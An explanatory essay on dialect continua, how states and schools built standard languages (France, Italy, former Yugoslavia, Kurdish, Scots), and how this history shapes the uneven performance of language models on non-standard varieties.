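# Dialect continua, standard languages and the uneven performance of English-centric AI

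## What dialect continua, standard languages and language models are

A dialect continuum is a chain of local forms of speech in which neighbours understand each other but people from distant points on the chain may not. Such chains cover large parts of Europe, India, China and the Arab world, or did until recently. A standard language has codified spelling, grammar and vocabulary, which institutions such as schools and courts enforce. It usually grew out of one part of a continuum and then spread over the rest. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.

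Language models learn from written text, which is mostly in standard languages and more often in English than in any other language. The models tend to work less well for speakers of Scots, African American Vernacular English, Bavarian or regional Bengali than for speakers of standard English. Most of the vocabulary for describing this problem comes from linguists, who were arguing about where one language stops and the next begins long before the question mattered for software.

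### Varieties and the chains they form

The words *language* and *dialect* both carry assumptions. In *Dialectology*, Chambers and Trudgill (1998) argue that everyone speaks at least one dialect and that standard English is one dialect among others. They reject the ordinary use of *dialect* to mean rustic or incorrect speech. When they want a neutral term, they use *variety*, which covers any form of speech or writing that a group shares. Yorkshire English, Leeds English and the English of middle-class Leeds are all varieties. Chambers and Trudgill reserve *accent* for differences of pronunciation alone. Someone who says *I done it last night* and a neighbour who says *I did it last night* differ in grammar, and so in dialect.

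Across an old farming region, speech differs slightly from one village to the next, and the differences add up. Neighbouring villages understand each other, but villages at opposite ends of the region might not. Such a chain is called a dialect continuum. The West Romance continuum runs from the coast of Portugal to the centre of Belgium and down to the south of Italy. Speakers of standard Portuguese, Spanish, French and Italian have difficulty understanding each other, but villagers on either side of the Portuguese–Spanish border talk without trouble. The West Germanic continuum links Vienna to Ostend in the same way. *Dialect Intelligibility* (Gooskens, 2018) describes the chain across the German and Dutch areas as still unbroken in the early nineteenth century. Schooling and the standard languages have since opened gaps in it.

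A continuum can also run between social classes. In Jamaica, on Chambers and Trudgill's simplified account, the British at the top of society once spoke English and the enslaved Africans at the bottom spoke Jamaican Creole, a related but very different language. Centuries of contact then produced intermediate varieties. The range now runs from *it's my book* to something like *a fi mi buk dat*, with several forms in between. Most speakers shift within part of this range depending on the occasion. Because there is no clear point where English ends, schools treat all the children as speakers of English, and teach and examine them in it. Chambers and Trudgill suspect that this explains some of the children's poor results.

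### Why understanding alone cannot draw the borders

One way to divide a dialect continuum into languages is by mutual intelligibility. Two varieties are mutually intelligible if speakers of each can understand the other without having studied it, and a language would then be a set of mutually intelligible dialects. Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, used this as its main criterion and listed 7,105 languages in 2013. In Europe, the criterion gives results that few Europeans would accept. Danes, Swedes and Norwegians can understand each other with some effort, so they would all speak one language, while German would count as several languages.

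Tosco (2021), in *Measuring languageness*, readily accepts odd results, which are not in themselves an objection. Researchers can measure understanding by asking people how much they think they understand or, better, by setting a task and counting the right answers. In one such experiment, which Tosco reports, Marco Tamburelli gave 18 sentences in Lombard, a variety spoken in northern Italy, to Italian speakers who had never been exposed to it, and asked them to write down the Italian for the last word of each. They averaged 44.3%, far below the 75% that Tosco gives as the usual minimum for acceptable communication. By that measure Lombard is a language in its own right, although Italians commonly call it a dialect.

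The scores depend on the listeners. Dutch people understand German better than Germans understand Dutch, partly because Dutch schools teach German. But when Gooskens and two colleagues tested children aged 9 to 12 who knew nothing of the other language, the Dutch children still did better, so some of the imbalance lies in the languages themselves. Listeners' willingness to understand also matters. Chambers and Trudgill recount an African case in which a large group claimed to understand a smaller group's language, while the smaller group denied understanding theirs. The larger group wanted the smaller group's territory and used the supposedly common language as an argument for taking it.

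Even with perfect tests and willing listeners, a problem would remain, as a made-up chain of five villages, A to E, shows. Neighbours understand 90% of each other's speech, and understanding falls by 10 percentage points with each further step along the chain. People from A and D therefore understand 70% of each other's speech, and people from A and E 60%. If the threshold for speaking the same language is 70%, D shares a language with both A and E, but A and E speak different languages.

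The 70% threshold leads to a contradiction because understanding at least 70% doesn't carry over from one pair to the next, as speaking the same language must. If A speaks the same language as D, and D speaks the same language as E, then A must speak the same language as E. Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. At 80%, the contradiction appears between A, C and E. At 60%, all five villages speak one language, but only because the chain stops at E, and a sixth village would bring the contradiction back.

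One partial solution, proposed by the linguist Harald Hammarström, is to count the smallest number of groups into which the varieties can be sorted so that everyone within a group understands everyone else. For the five villages at 70%, that number is two, but there are eight ways to divide them, because only A and E have to be apart and each of the other three can go with either. Even if each language must occupy an unbroken stretch of the chain, four divisions remain, one for each gap between neighbours. Tosco concedes that the method gives the number of languages without showing which varieties belong to which.

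Tamburelli would settle such ties by keeping the closest varieties together. This does not help in the invented chain, where every step is equal, but it often would in real chains, where steps vary in size. The result still depends on the threshold. At 85%, the same villages speak three languages instead of two. Several researchers have proposed thresholds, but Gooskens finds no agreement on one.

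Some evidence suggests that the cut-off is less arbitrary than textbooks make it seem. In *How to distinguish languages and dialects*, Wichmann compared word lists from more than 7,000 varieties and found that the distances between them tend to form two clusters, one of close pairs and one of distant pairs, with the dividing point in a similar place across the data. This is good reason to think that many pairs are clearly dialects of one language or clearly not. But a threshold on distance still compares two varieties at a time, as a threshold on understanding does, so A, D and E can produce the same contradiction.

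Intelligibility between varieties can also change. Piller and Grey (2018) point out that schooling in a common standard can create it where it was lacking, and that a national border can destroy it when each side has a different standard.

### Distance, development and dependence

The German linguist Heinz Kloss separated two grounds for calling a variety a language. One is *Abstand*, or distance. Basque has no known relatives and resembles neither French nor Spanish, so nobody can take it for a dialect of either, whatever its legal position. The other is *Ausbau*, or development, which means that people have built a variety up for use in public life and serious writing. *Glocalisation and the Ausbau sociolinguistics of modern Europe* (Trudgill, 2004) gives the example of Polish, Slovak and Czech. They belong to one continuum, and Slovaks can talk with both Poles and Czechs, but each language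 has its own spelling, dictionaries, grammar books, literature and state.

The two grounds are independent. Slovak is highly developed but close to Polish, while Lombard is much less developed but, on Tamburelli's figures, far from Italian. Both grounds are also matters of degree, so Fishman, in *Rethinking the Ausbau–Abstand dichotomy into a continuous and multivariate system*, proposed treating them as two separate scales. Gooskens credits Tamburelli with noticing that development is also circular. A variety often needs recognition as a language to gain a right to be used in schools and courts, but it needs that kind of use to be recognised as a language.

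In 1968 William Stewart introduced a second pair of terms, *autonomy* and *heteronomy*, to describe how varieties on a continuum relate to each other. An autonomous variety has its own norms, while a heteronomous variety depends on another, which its speakers read and write, regard as the proper form of their own speech, and move towards when they want to sound correct. Standard Dutch is autonomous, and the local dialects of the Netherlands are heteronomous with respect to it. Very similar dialects across the border in Germany depend on standard German.

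A dialect can come to depend on a different autonomous variety without any change in how people speak. Until Sweden took it in war in 1658, what is now southern Sweden belonged to Denmark, and people counted its dialects as Danish. Within about forty years, according to an account that Chambers and Trudgill repeat, people generally counted the same dialects as Swedish. In everyday use, then, "a language" means an autonomous variety together with all the varieties that depend on it. That is roughly the point of the old joke, which Trudgill attributes to Max Weinreich, that a language is a dialect with an army and a navy. Basque is a counterexample, since people count it as a language even though it has no state of its own.

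A *standard variety* is autonomous and has codified norms and institutions that enforce them. States, printers and schools produce it over generations. A *non-standard variety* lacks such norms or the institutions to enforce them, and the label is not a judgment of its quality.

Heteronomy is probably the most useful of these ideas for anyone interested in AI, because it predicts which variety people write in. Trudgill imagines a Slovak and a Pole from opposite sides of the border who chat easily and then go home, where one writes to a grandmother in Slovak and the other corrects the children's Polish homework. Neither has any reason to write in the dialect they have just spoken. So millions of people can speak a dependent variety every day and write very little in it.

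### What a language model is

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training, usually with tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries. A common method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token. Frequent words in the sample end up as one token each. The software splits a rare word, or a familiar word in an unfamiliar spelling, into several tokens, which puts non-standard writing at a disadvantage.

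The model itself is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for turning a sequence of tokens into a probability for every token that might come next. In *pre-training*, the first and longest stage, developers run the model over trillions of tokens from web pages, books and other sources. At each position, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. This reduces a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token.

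Suppose that after the words *last night I* the model gives *did* a probability of 2% and *done* 0.1%. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 3.9 when the next word is *did* and about 6.9 when it is *done*. Over many examples, the average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the real proportions. If writers in the training text use *did* here twenty times as often as *done*, the best prediction makes *did* twenty times as likely, regardless of which form is considered correct. The model's predictions therefore reflect the habits of whoever wrote the text, in proportion to how much they wrote. The model also learns which contexts go with which habits, so a few earlier sentences in a non-standard variety can raise the probability of *done*.

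Developers choose that text from a much larger collection. They sort the collection by language with automatic labelling tools and throw out whatever their filters rate as poor. A variety can be scarce in the training data because few people write it or because the filters removed it.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. *Post-training* covers the later stages that shape how it answers. Developers typically begin by training the model to imitate examples of good answers. Then people, or other models, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers often use these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers as the raters would, and adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. For mathematics or programming, an automatic check of the result can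 replace the rater.

Raters' preferences about language can enter unintentionally at this point. If raters judge answers in standard spelling and grammar to be more helpful or competent, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and the language model learns to write that way. A model may therefore understand a nonstandard variety fairly well from pre-training but never write it unless a user asks.

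### Two levels of dominance

English dominates the text from which language models learn. Within each language that has a standard variety, including English, that variety also dominates the non-standard ones. Both imbalances affect speakers of Bavarian, because the training text contains less German than English and most of the German is standard German. Only the second affects speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), since English text is abundant but mainly in Standard American English (SAE) and other standard forms.

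A good score in German shows how well a model handles standard German, but it is only limited evidence of how well the model handles Bavarian. Researchers call a variety *low-resource* when it has little usable digital text or speech for training, but some low-resource varieties can benefit more than others from data in a related language. Basque has far less text than English and no close relative whose data could help. Bavarian also has little text, but it is closely related to standard German, which has some of the most training data of any language, so some of what a model learns from standard German should carry over.

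The same closeness makes Bavarian easy to mistake for German, or for bad German. Tools that sort training text usually give each document one language label, so sorting text from a continuum requires choosing a border somewhere between A and E.

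## How states and schools make a standard language

Clerks, printers, teachers and governments took centuries to make standard German and French out of dialects that varied from village to village. Haugen (1966), in *Dialect, Language, Nation*, divided that work into four steps: selecting a norm, codifying it, elaborating it for new uses and getting people to accept it. The goal is "minimal variation in form" together with "maximal variation in function". Ideally, every word has one spelling and one pronunciation, and people can use the same language for a joke, a contract and a physics paper. No real language fully meets this goal, though Haugen thought French came closest in Europe.

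### Haugen's four steps

Selection is the choice of a variety to build on. If a country has a recognised elite with its own variety, Haugen expected that variety to be chosen almost automatically. Where several groups are roughly equal, choosing one group's variety gives that group prestige and an advantage in competing for power, and the others resist. Planners can then look for a dialect in the middle of the continuum or create a composite. Haugen lists three ways to create one: reconstruct a common ancestor of the dialects, go back to older writings, or take the forms that most people use. These methods can easily produce different results for a particular word.

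In Norway, selection did not produce a single standard. After four centuries of union with Denmark, educated Norwegians wrote Danish. Ivar Aasen, a nineteenth-century philologist, constructed a rival standard from rural dialects, and since 1885 the country has had two official written forms. Selection can also happen without anyone intending it. In *Dialect, language, nation*, a review of Haugen's model after fifty years, Joseph, Rutten and Vosters (2020) point out that a variety may first become usual in legal or religious writing and only later become the standard.

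Grammarians, dictionary-makers, academies and education ministries codify a language, fixing its form in spelling rules, dictionaries and grammars. Speech keeps changing, so the code goes out of date, and Haugen thought it unrealistic to hope to fix a language permanently. A code can also be too rigid. The Romance languages replaced Latin once writing and speech differed so much that very few people would make the effort to learn Latin.

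Novelists, scientists, translators and civil servants do most of the work of elaboration, which Kloss called *Ausbau*. He thought that new standards tend to develop in a certain order. People first use the variety for humour and folklore, then for lyric poetry, then for stories. The crucial stage is serious expository prose, which is followed by technical, scientific and official writing. Finnish and Hebrew both reached the last stage, though Finnish began as an unwritten vernacular and Hebrew as a written language without everyday speakers. A variety that stops developing early can have a fine literature and still lack manuals, encyclopaedias and court judgments, which make up a large part of the text useful for training a language model.

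Acceptance means that people learn the standard and use it. Learning takes effort, so Haugen asked what people gain from it. A government can offer posts and power, a church salvation, and a nation membership. Where birth fixes a person's status, a population may go centuries without adopting the standard. Haugen later renamed this step *implementation* to include the writers, institutions and governments that spread the standard.

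States and schools vary in how well they establish a standard. The Dutch government introduced an official spelling and grammar for schools at the start of the nineteenth century. Three researchers, summarised by Joseph and colleagues, compared texts from before and after the reform and were surprised to find that the new spelling had spread fairly well. Low German and Scots both started to develop standards but stopped, largely because a powerful close relative (High German and English, respectively) was spreading in the same territory.

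### How neighbouring speech comes to count as wrong

In 1490 William Caxton, England's first printer, told a story about merchants who went ashore in Kent. One asked a woman for *eggys*, and she answered that she spoke no French. Another asked for *eyren*, the southern word, and she understood. Caxton wondered which word to write. A printer has to choose one, and hundreds of copies then spread that choice wherever the book sells. Printing can therefore standardise spelling even when nobody is trying to reform it. Anja Voeste, whose study Joseph and colleagues cite, argues that German spelling converged in the sixteenth century more because of technical changes in printing than because of grammarians' debates.

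Printing only makes one form familiar, while schools teach that others, such as *eyren*, are mistakes. A child who writes *I done it* may be following the grammar of the local dialect correctly, but a teacher who marks by the standard grammar sees a failed attempt at *I did it*. James and Lesley Milroy, British sociolinguists who extended Haugen's model in 1985, called this stage *prescription*. Compulsory schooling subjects every child to it, including children who hear nothing like the standard at home.

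School language policies do not always work. According to Fouka (2023), they succeeded in nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia but had no effect in the early twentieth-century United States. Caminal, Di Paolo and Ferrer note that bilingual education was common until 1917 in parts of the Midwest with many German immigrants. Some states then banned German as a language of instruction. Fouka argues that parents who oppose such a policy put more effort into their own culture at home, and that peers can amplify this reaction into a backlash.

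After young men leave school, conscription puts them in barracks with recruits from distant parts of a continuum, under one language of command. Each recruit learns which of his village words puzzle the others, and has a reason to drop them. This is one setting for *dialect levelling*, in which speakers of different dialects mix and local forms disappear while widespread ones survive.

Levelling can happen without direction from an army or a school. Paul Kerswill and Ann Williams recorded 48 children in Milton Keynes, an English new town founded in 1967 whose residents had come from many places. The four-year-olds still sounded much like their caregivers, while the twelve-year-olds sounded more like each other. Levelled speech is more uniform than the speech it replaces, but it can still differ greatly from the standard.

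Public employment penalises the remaining differences. Once a post office hires clerks by written examination, an applicant may be rejected for a spelling that any neighbour could read. Parents who notice this have a good reason to stop speaking the local variety to their children, however they feel about it.

### French from Grégoire to Ferry

On 4 June 1794 Henri Grégoire, a bishop and revolutionary politician, addressed the National Convention on the need for a single language. He estimated in *Rapport du représentant Grégoire sur la nécessité d’établir l’uniformité de la langue* that at least 6 million people, mainly in the countryside, did not know French, and that about 6 million more could barely hold a conversation in it. He thought no more than 3 million spoke it "purely".

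Later writers sometimes drop the adverb "purely" and give 3 million as the number of French speakers. France had about 27 million inhabitants, so Grégoire's own figures imply that about 15 million could hold a conversation in French, most of them in a form he considered impure. With no census available, he relied partly on replies to a questionnaire he had sent to educated correspondents, and he was arguing for a policy.

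His main argument was about equality. Any citizen of a republic may hold office, he reasoned, but if people who could not write French held it, their badly worded documents would endanger everyone's rights, and if they were kept out, a new aristocracy would form. He dismissed translation as slow and expensive, and claimed that the local varieties had no words for politics. Some communes, he said, had taken the word *décret*, which the Convention used for its laws, to mean an arrest warrant. A single vine variety had 30 names in parts of the south, so farmers could not use books about vines.

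Grégoire knew that he was dealing with a continuum. He remarked that speech differed between neighbouring villages, and even between streets in the same town. He nevertheless counted 30 *patois*, a dismissive French word for local speech. He included the German of Alsace and the Italian of Corsica among them because he thought both had degenerated.

In January 1794 the Convention voted to send French teachers to the departments where French was least known, but few arrived. The Guizot law of 1833 had much more effect. It required every commune with over 500 inhabitants to open and fund a primary school for boys, and the number of schools nearly doubled within a decade, according to Comperat's master's thesis on the period. Even so, an official survey of 1863 classed 8,381 of 37,510 communes as not French-speaking.

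As France's education minister, Jules Ferry made primary school free in 1881 and compulsory from age 6 to 13 in 1882. School regulations allowed only French in class. In Brittany and the south, some teachers gave a child they caught speaking the local language a token, such as a wooden clog to hang round the neck. The child passed it to the next offender, and the teacher punished whoever had it at the end of the day.

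The 500-inhabitant rule lets researchers separate the effect of schools from other changes, such as railways and migration. Communes of 480 and 520 people are much alike, but the law required only the larger ones to have a school, so a jump in some later outcome at exactly 500 inhabitants is probably due to the law. *State intervention, education supply and economic growth in nineteenth-century France* (Montalbo, 2021) used this comparison, known as a regression discontinuity, and found that primary schooling raised the later growth of municipalities.

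*French* (Blanc and Kubo, 2023) assembles data on the languages people spoke in each municipality just before 1900, and concludes from a natural experiment that state schooling had made those languages more uniform. *The Making of France* (Blanc, 2026) confirms this with a regression discontinuity, and adds that local educated elites and an existing demand for education were instrumental. This fits Haugen's view of acceptance, since schools spread French best among people who already saw a use for it.

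Coercion by itself can strengthen loyalty to a region rather than to the state. In *The origins of common identity*, Dehdari and Gehring compared municipalities on either side of the line that once divided Alsace and Lorraine. They found a stronger regional identity where people had suffered more from war, occupation and repression. But they measured identity rather than language use, and people who speak French can still feel strongly Alsatian.

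### Italian in 1861

Italian had gone through selection and codification long before there was an Italian state. In 1525 the Venetian scholar Pietro Bembo recommended the Florentine of the great fourteenth-century writers as the model for literature, and in 1612 the Accademia della Crusca in Florence published a dictionary. Most people who wrote this language did not speak it at home. Haugen gives the example of Piedmontese, which had its own long tradition of writing and grammatical study but became a "dialect" because the standard came from Tuscany.

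When Italy unified in 1861, about three-quarters of its people could not read. In 1963 the linguist Tullio De Mauro estimated that only 2.5% of the population at unification, around 600,000 out of 25 million, could speak Italian. In 1982 Arrigo Castellani, a historian of the language, put the figure at nearly 9%, possibly a little higher, or more than 2 million people.

The two estimates differ mostly because De Mauro and Castellani disagreed about who counted as an Italian speaker. De Mauro counted people in Tuscany and Rome only if they could read and write, and people elsewhere only if they had gone beyond elementary school. Castellani counted most Tuscans whether or not they could read, because their everyday speech was close to the standard. Even by Castellani's higher estimate, about nine in ten Italians did not speak the national language.

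The new Italian state had to decide how to spread a common language. The novelist Alessandro Manzoni had rewritten his best-known novel in the usage of educated Florentines, and in 1868 he proposed using a dictionary and teachers from Tuscany to spread the Florentine spoken at the time. The linguist Graziadio Ascoli objected in 1873 that a language could not spread by decree from one city. He argued that Germany had a common language without a linguistic capital because so many people there read, wrote and exchanged ideas.

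Later events mostly supported Ascoli's view. Parliament made elementary school compulsory in 1877, but only from age 6 to 9, and many children did not attend. De Mauro credited much of the spread of spoken Italian to the civil service, migration to the cities, newspapers, television and the army, which mixed recruits from different regions. After a century and a half of schooling and mass media, almost everyone had learned the standard, but many people still spoke a dialect as well. In a national survey in 2015, 46% of people said that they spoke mainly Italian with their families, 32% both Italian and a dialect, and 14% mainly a dialect.

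### Four standards on one dialect

Several standards in the former Yugoslavia grew from almost the same variety, whereas in France and Italy one standard spread over many varieties. Linguists sort the region's dialects by whether their word for "what" is *što*, *kaj* or *ča*. In 1850 Serbian and Croatian writers meeting in Vienna recommended a *što* dialect, Shtokavian, as the common basis for writing. In 1954 participants at another meeting, in Novi Sad, declared that Serbs, Croats and Montenegrins had one language with two pronunciations and two alphabets. In 1966 Haugen still listed Serbo-Croatian as a single language with more than one standard form. A year later, leading Croatian cultural institutions publicly demanded recognition for a separate Croatian literary language.

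After Yugoslavia broke up, each new state got its own standard language. Croatia's 1990 constitution named Croatian as the official language. Serbia had a new Serbian spelling manual by 1993. The 1995 Dayton peace agreement had Bosnian, Croatian, Serbian and English versions, and a Bosnian spelling manual came out in 1996. Montenegro made Montenegrin official in its 2007 constitution, and in 2009 added two letters, *ś* and *ź*, for sounds that have no letter of their own in the other alphabets.

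The four standards differ noticeably in vocabulary and only slightly in grammar. Coffee is usually *kafa* in Serbian and *kava* in Croatian, and Bosnian codifiers favour *kahva*. Milk is *mleko* in the form of Serbian usually used in Belgrade and *mlijeko* in the other three standards. Someone who can read a newspaper in one standard can read one in the others. The traditional dialect around Zagreb, a *kaj* dialect, differs more from standard Croatian than standard Croatian does from standard Serbian, so dividing languages by mutual intelligibility alone would separate that dialect from standard Croatian before it separated standard Croatian from standard Serbian.

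The codes exist because four governments wanted them and had the schools, publishers and broadcasters to use them. Speakers do not always accept the official divisions. In Montenegro's 2011 census, 43% of people called their language Serbian and 37% called it Montenegrin. In 2017, writers and linguists from all four countries published a declaration that the countries share one language with several standard forms.

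The four standards give companies and researchers who collect text four labels for largely interchangeable material. The region's *kaj* and *ča* dialects still have little text and no standard close to them.

### Kurdish across several states

Kurdish is roughly the reverse case, a large continuum that no single state has standardised. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) puts the number of speakers at over 40 million. Most live in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria. Each government set its own rules, so selection and codification happened more than once, under very different conditions.

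Speakers of Kurmanji, the northern varieties of Kurdish, mostly write in a Latin alphabet that Celadet Bedirxan, an exile from Turkey, published in Damascus in 1932. Speakers of Sorani, or Central Kurdish, write in an adapted Arabic script. Sorani had an early advantage because Iraq allowed some schooling and publishing in it. The 2005 Iraqi constitution made Kurdish an official language alongside Arabic without specifying a variety.

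Turkey kept Kurdish out of schools for most of the twentieth century, and a law effectively banned publishing in it from 1983 to 1991. Well into this century, Turkish officials objected even to the letters *q*, *w* and *x*, because Kurdish uses them and the Turkish alphabet does not.

The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much usable text a language has. Kurdish has about four times as many speakers as Czech, but Czech has had a state, a school system and publishers for generations. According to Platzgummer and colleagues, Kurmanji and Sorani now have modest resources for language technology, while Southern Kurdish, Hawrami and Zazaki have almost none.

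### The case for standards and the case against

The practical case for a standard is strong, and Grégoire made most of it in 1794. A standard lets people from opposite ends of a continuum understand each other, and it lets every citizen read the law and apply for the same jobs. Caminal and colleagues mention that creating large unified markets is another incentive for governments.

Publishing is the simplest example of how a standard language saves money. Suppose each edition of a textbook costs €100,000 to write and edit, before any printing. A single edition for a million pupils costs €0.10 per pupil. If those pupils instead need ten editions, each in a local variety for 100,000 pupils, the cost rises to €1 per pupil. Small communities face the highest costs, at €20 per pupil for an edition that serves 5,000. Computer translation can lower these costs, but only for varieties that the software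 handles well.

The critics mostly accept that a shared written form is useful. They object to the accompanying belief that only the standard is correct and everything else is a defective version of it. Sociolinguists call this *standard language ideology*. The Milroys traced standardisation to an intolerance of "optional variability", meaning cases where a language has two ways to say the same thing. *I done it* and *I did it* are equally clear, so clarity can't be the reason to suppress one of them.

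In 1982 the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a more economic explanation. He described a linguistic market in which employers, examiners and officials set the value of each way of speaking. Schools teach nearly everyone to recognise the standard language as legitimate, but far fewer people to master it. People who haven't mastered it correct themselves, fall silent or push their children to speak differently, without being forced. This helps explain why a dialect can decline fastest after people are no longer openly punished for speaking it.

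In the anthropologist Susan Gal's analysis, as Platzgummer and colleagues summarise it, a standard language draws its authority from two ideas, anonymity and authenticity. A standard can seem anonymous, belonging to everyone and no one in particular, although it started as the speech of particular people. Dialects, by contrast, seem to belong to a place and to the past. Writing in dialect therefore seems to make a statement in a way that writing in the standard does not.

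The savings, the wider access and Grégoire's serious worry about a closed class of officeholders are good reasons to teach everyone a standard. They are much weaker reasons to treat the way a child already speaks as a mistake, since doing so neither lowers printing costs nor opens up jobs. Bourdieu's point also counts against Grégoire's solution, because if jobs depend on the standard and some children learn it at home while others have to learn it at school, a single language can preserve the inequality that Grégoire wanted it to remove.

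Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) extend the critique to language models in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, arguing that the models present standard languages, especially Standard American English, as the default.

### Uniform text and language models

Britta Schneider, a German sociolinguist, argues that language models depend on this history. Schneider and Migge, in *The colonial roots and continuities of AI language culture*, write that prediction works well because models learn from many standardised texts, in which similar sequences of words recur. On this view, generations of schoolteachers and copy editors standardised such texts long before anyone thought of using them as data. In a fuller version of the argument, Platzgummer and colleagues write that the spread of standards, together with universal schooling and mass literacy, produced enough uniform text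 to model statistically.

A simple calculation gives the argument some support. Suppose a model correctly assigns a probability of 100% to the next word, but writers spell that word in two equally common ways and the context doesn't indicate which one to expect. The model's best prediction is 50% for each spelling, which gives a penalty of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. With four equally common spellings the penalty is about 1.39, and with a single spelling it is zero. Variation also reduces the number of training examples for each spelling. A word that occurs 1,000 times in four equally common spellings supplies only 250 examples of each.

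The same arithmetic also limits the argument. If each writer sticks to one spelling, earlier sentences shift the model's predictions towards it, and most of the extra penalty disappears. Models handle British and American spelling this way, and they learn dozens of languages from one mixed collection of text. They need enough repetition of each pattern, which a consistent non-standard variety could supply if people wrote enough of it.

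A standard is not enough without a large quantity of text. Irish, Estonian and Basque all have codified standards, but Platzgummer and colleagues describe their lack of training data as a substantial challenge. The same article describes the German dialects of South Tyrol, in northern Italy, which are largely missing from training data even though about 300,000 people speak them every day and widely use them in informal writing. Standardisation and quantity usually go together, because schools and publishers produce both, so history alone can't show which matters more. A cleaner test would be to train models on two equal-sized sets of text in the same variety, one with uniform spelling and one with free spelling.

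Joseph and colleagues report that European writing, including private letters and diaries as well as print, was far less uniform into the nineteenth century than scholars used to think. This weakens the claim that people have been producing standardised text for centuries. Letters by German emigrants to North America, for instance, contain forms that are standard today but that printed books of the time left out. Models have probably been trained on very little of this writing, since printed books are much more likely to be digitised than a family's letters. Some of the uniformity in the training text therefore comes from what people chose to print, keep and scan.

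Uniform training text explains only part of the uniformity in a model's output. According to *Digital accents, homogeneity-by-design, and the evolving social science of written language*, generative AI systematically fails to capture the breadth of expression in human writing. If a model's output is narrower than the text it learned from, some of the narrowing must come from how developers select the text, train the model or shape its answers, rather than from schools and printers.

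## Scots: a language without an agreed written standard

Scots is the closest relative of English. People speak it across Lowland Scotland, in the Northern Isles and in parts of Northern Ireland. In 1500 the Scottish court and most of the administration wrote in Scots, and it was well on the way to a written standard. English then replaced it in most kinds of writing, while most Lowlanders went on speaking it. More than two million people now report some knowledge of Scots, but they have no agreed way to spell it.

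### How English replaced written Scots

Scots developed from the northern form of Old English. By about 1450, it had overtaken Latin as the main language of official documents and literature, according to *History of Scots* by Education Scotland, the national schools agency. Education Scotland dates the first statutes in Scots to after 1462, while the University of St Andrews, in *What is older scots?*, dates the first parliamentary records in the language to 1424.

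Writers at first called the language *Inglis*, or English, and the earliest known use of *Scottis* for it is from 1494. In 1513 the poet Gavin Douglas, translating Virgil, promised to keep out "sudron", the English of England. Douglas, an earl's son, had grown up speaking Scots, as Lowlanders of every rank did, so speaking it marked nobody as poor or uneducated. Written Scots was also becoming easier to tell from English, partly because writers in northern England were giving up dialects very similar to Scots for a standard based on London and the central Midlands.

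English reached Scottish readers mainly through books. Printing started late in Scotland, in 1508. Scottish writers widely imitated imported English books, according to Dictionaries of the Scots Language, which publishes the main historical dictionaries. When Scotland became Protestant in 1560, the reformers had no Bible in Scots and adopted the Geneva Bible, which was in English, so most of the population heard English read aloud in church every week. Adopting it was a practical choice and did not require hostility to Scots. John Knox, the leading reformer, wrote his history of the Reformation in Scots.

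In 1603 James VI of Scotland inherited the English throne and moved to London, taking the court and its patronage of writers with him. At seventeen he had published advice for poets, written in Scots, with forms such as *gif* for "if" and *haill* for "whole", but his 1604 pamphlet against tobacco is entirely in English. After 1610 most of the prose that Scottish writers published was heavily anglicised, apart from a few legal texts and some comic or satirical works. Private letters and diaries changed much more slowly, and some still contained a good deal of Scots in the eighteenth century.

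By the time the Scottish Parliament merged with the English one in 1707, the movement towards a standard written Scots had lost all its force, according to the University of St Andrews. The union came nearly a century after the main change in print, so it can't have caused that change. But it did close a parliament that had once kept its records in Scots.

During the eighteenth century the upper classes also stopped speaking Scots. From 1752 authors could consult long lists of Scots expressions to avoid, and the philosopher David Hume searched his own manuscripts for them. In the same decades Allan Ramsay, Robert Fergusson and Robert Burns revived Scots as a language for poetry, in a more colloquial style than that of the old court poets. In Kloss's order of development, Scots had returned to the earlier stage of humour, songs and stories. Some writers used it for other subjects, including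 a contributor to a Paisley journal who complained about the price of meal around 1800, but they were too few to build up a body of scientific, legal or administrative writing.

### What the schools did

The Education (Scotland) Act of 1872 made schooling compulsory from age 5 to 13 (University of Edinburgh, *The 1872 Education (Scotland) Act*). The Act promoted English and made no provision for Scots or Gaelic. Some teachers went further and beat children for using Scots, as older people in Orkney and elsewhere still remember.

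In 1938 the Educational Institute of Scotland, a teachers' organisation, reported on the speech of Glasgow children aged 5 to 12. In an extract that the Scots Language Centre reproduces, the institute said most pupils arrived speaking only the local dialect and then learned to write standard English. Schooling gradually removed the dialect from their writing but they kept it in conversation, which shows how a language can lose nearly all its writers even when most of its speakers remain.

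The harshest official criticism of Scots came from a government advisory council, whose report *Primary Education* (Fyfe, 1946) called it "not the language of 'educated' people anywhere" and unsuitable as a medium of education or culture. The council recommended that schools wage a "planned and unrelenting campaign" against "unlovely forms of speech masquerading as Scots".

That campaign mainly targeted the industrial areas, whose speech the council considered a vulgar jumble made worse by Hollywood. The council admired the everyday speech of country people around Aberdeen, but far more people lived in the industrial areas, so its respect covered only a minority of speakers. It also asked for anthologies of good Scots verse and prose, and for a weekly period on Scottish traditions and language in the last three years of primary school. In that period pupils would recite verse, hear stories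 and discuss proverbs, but they would not learn to write a letter or a report in Scots.

### From broad Scots to Scottish Standard English

Speech in Lowland Scotland now forms a continuum. *Scottish English*, an entry in the eWAVE atlas of English varieties, places Broad Scots at one end and Scottish Standard English at the other. Scottish Standard English has mostly standard vocabulary and grammar, a Scottish accent and some local expressions such as *to swither* (to hesitate). Broad Scots is most common in working-class and rural communities. Many people move along the range during the day, such as a child who speaks one way in the classroom and another in the playground.

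Scots also varies by region. In *Scots dialects*, the Scots Language Centre lists four main groups, Insular (Orkney and Shetland), Northern, Central and Southern, and divides them into ten smaller dialects. The Scots of the north-east is called Doric, and the varieties of several cities also have their own names.

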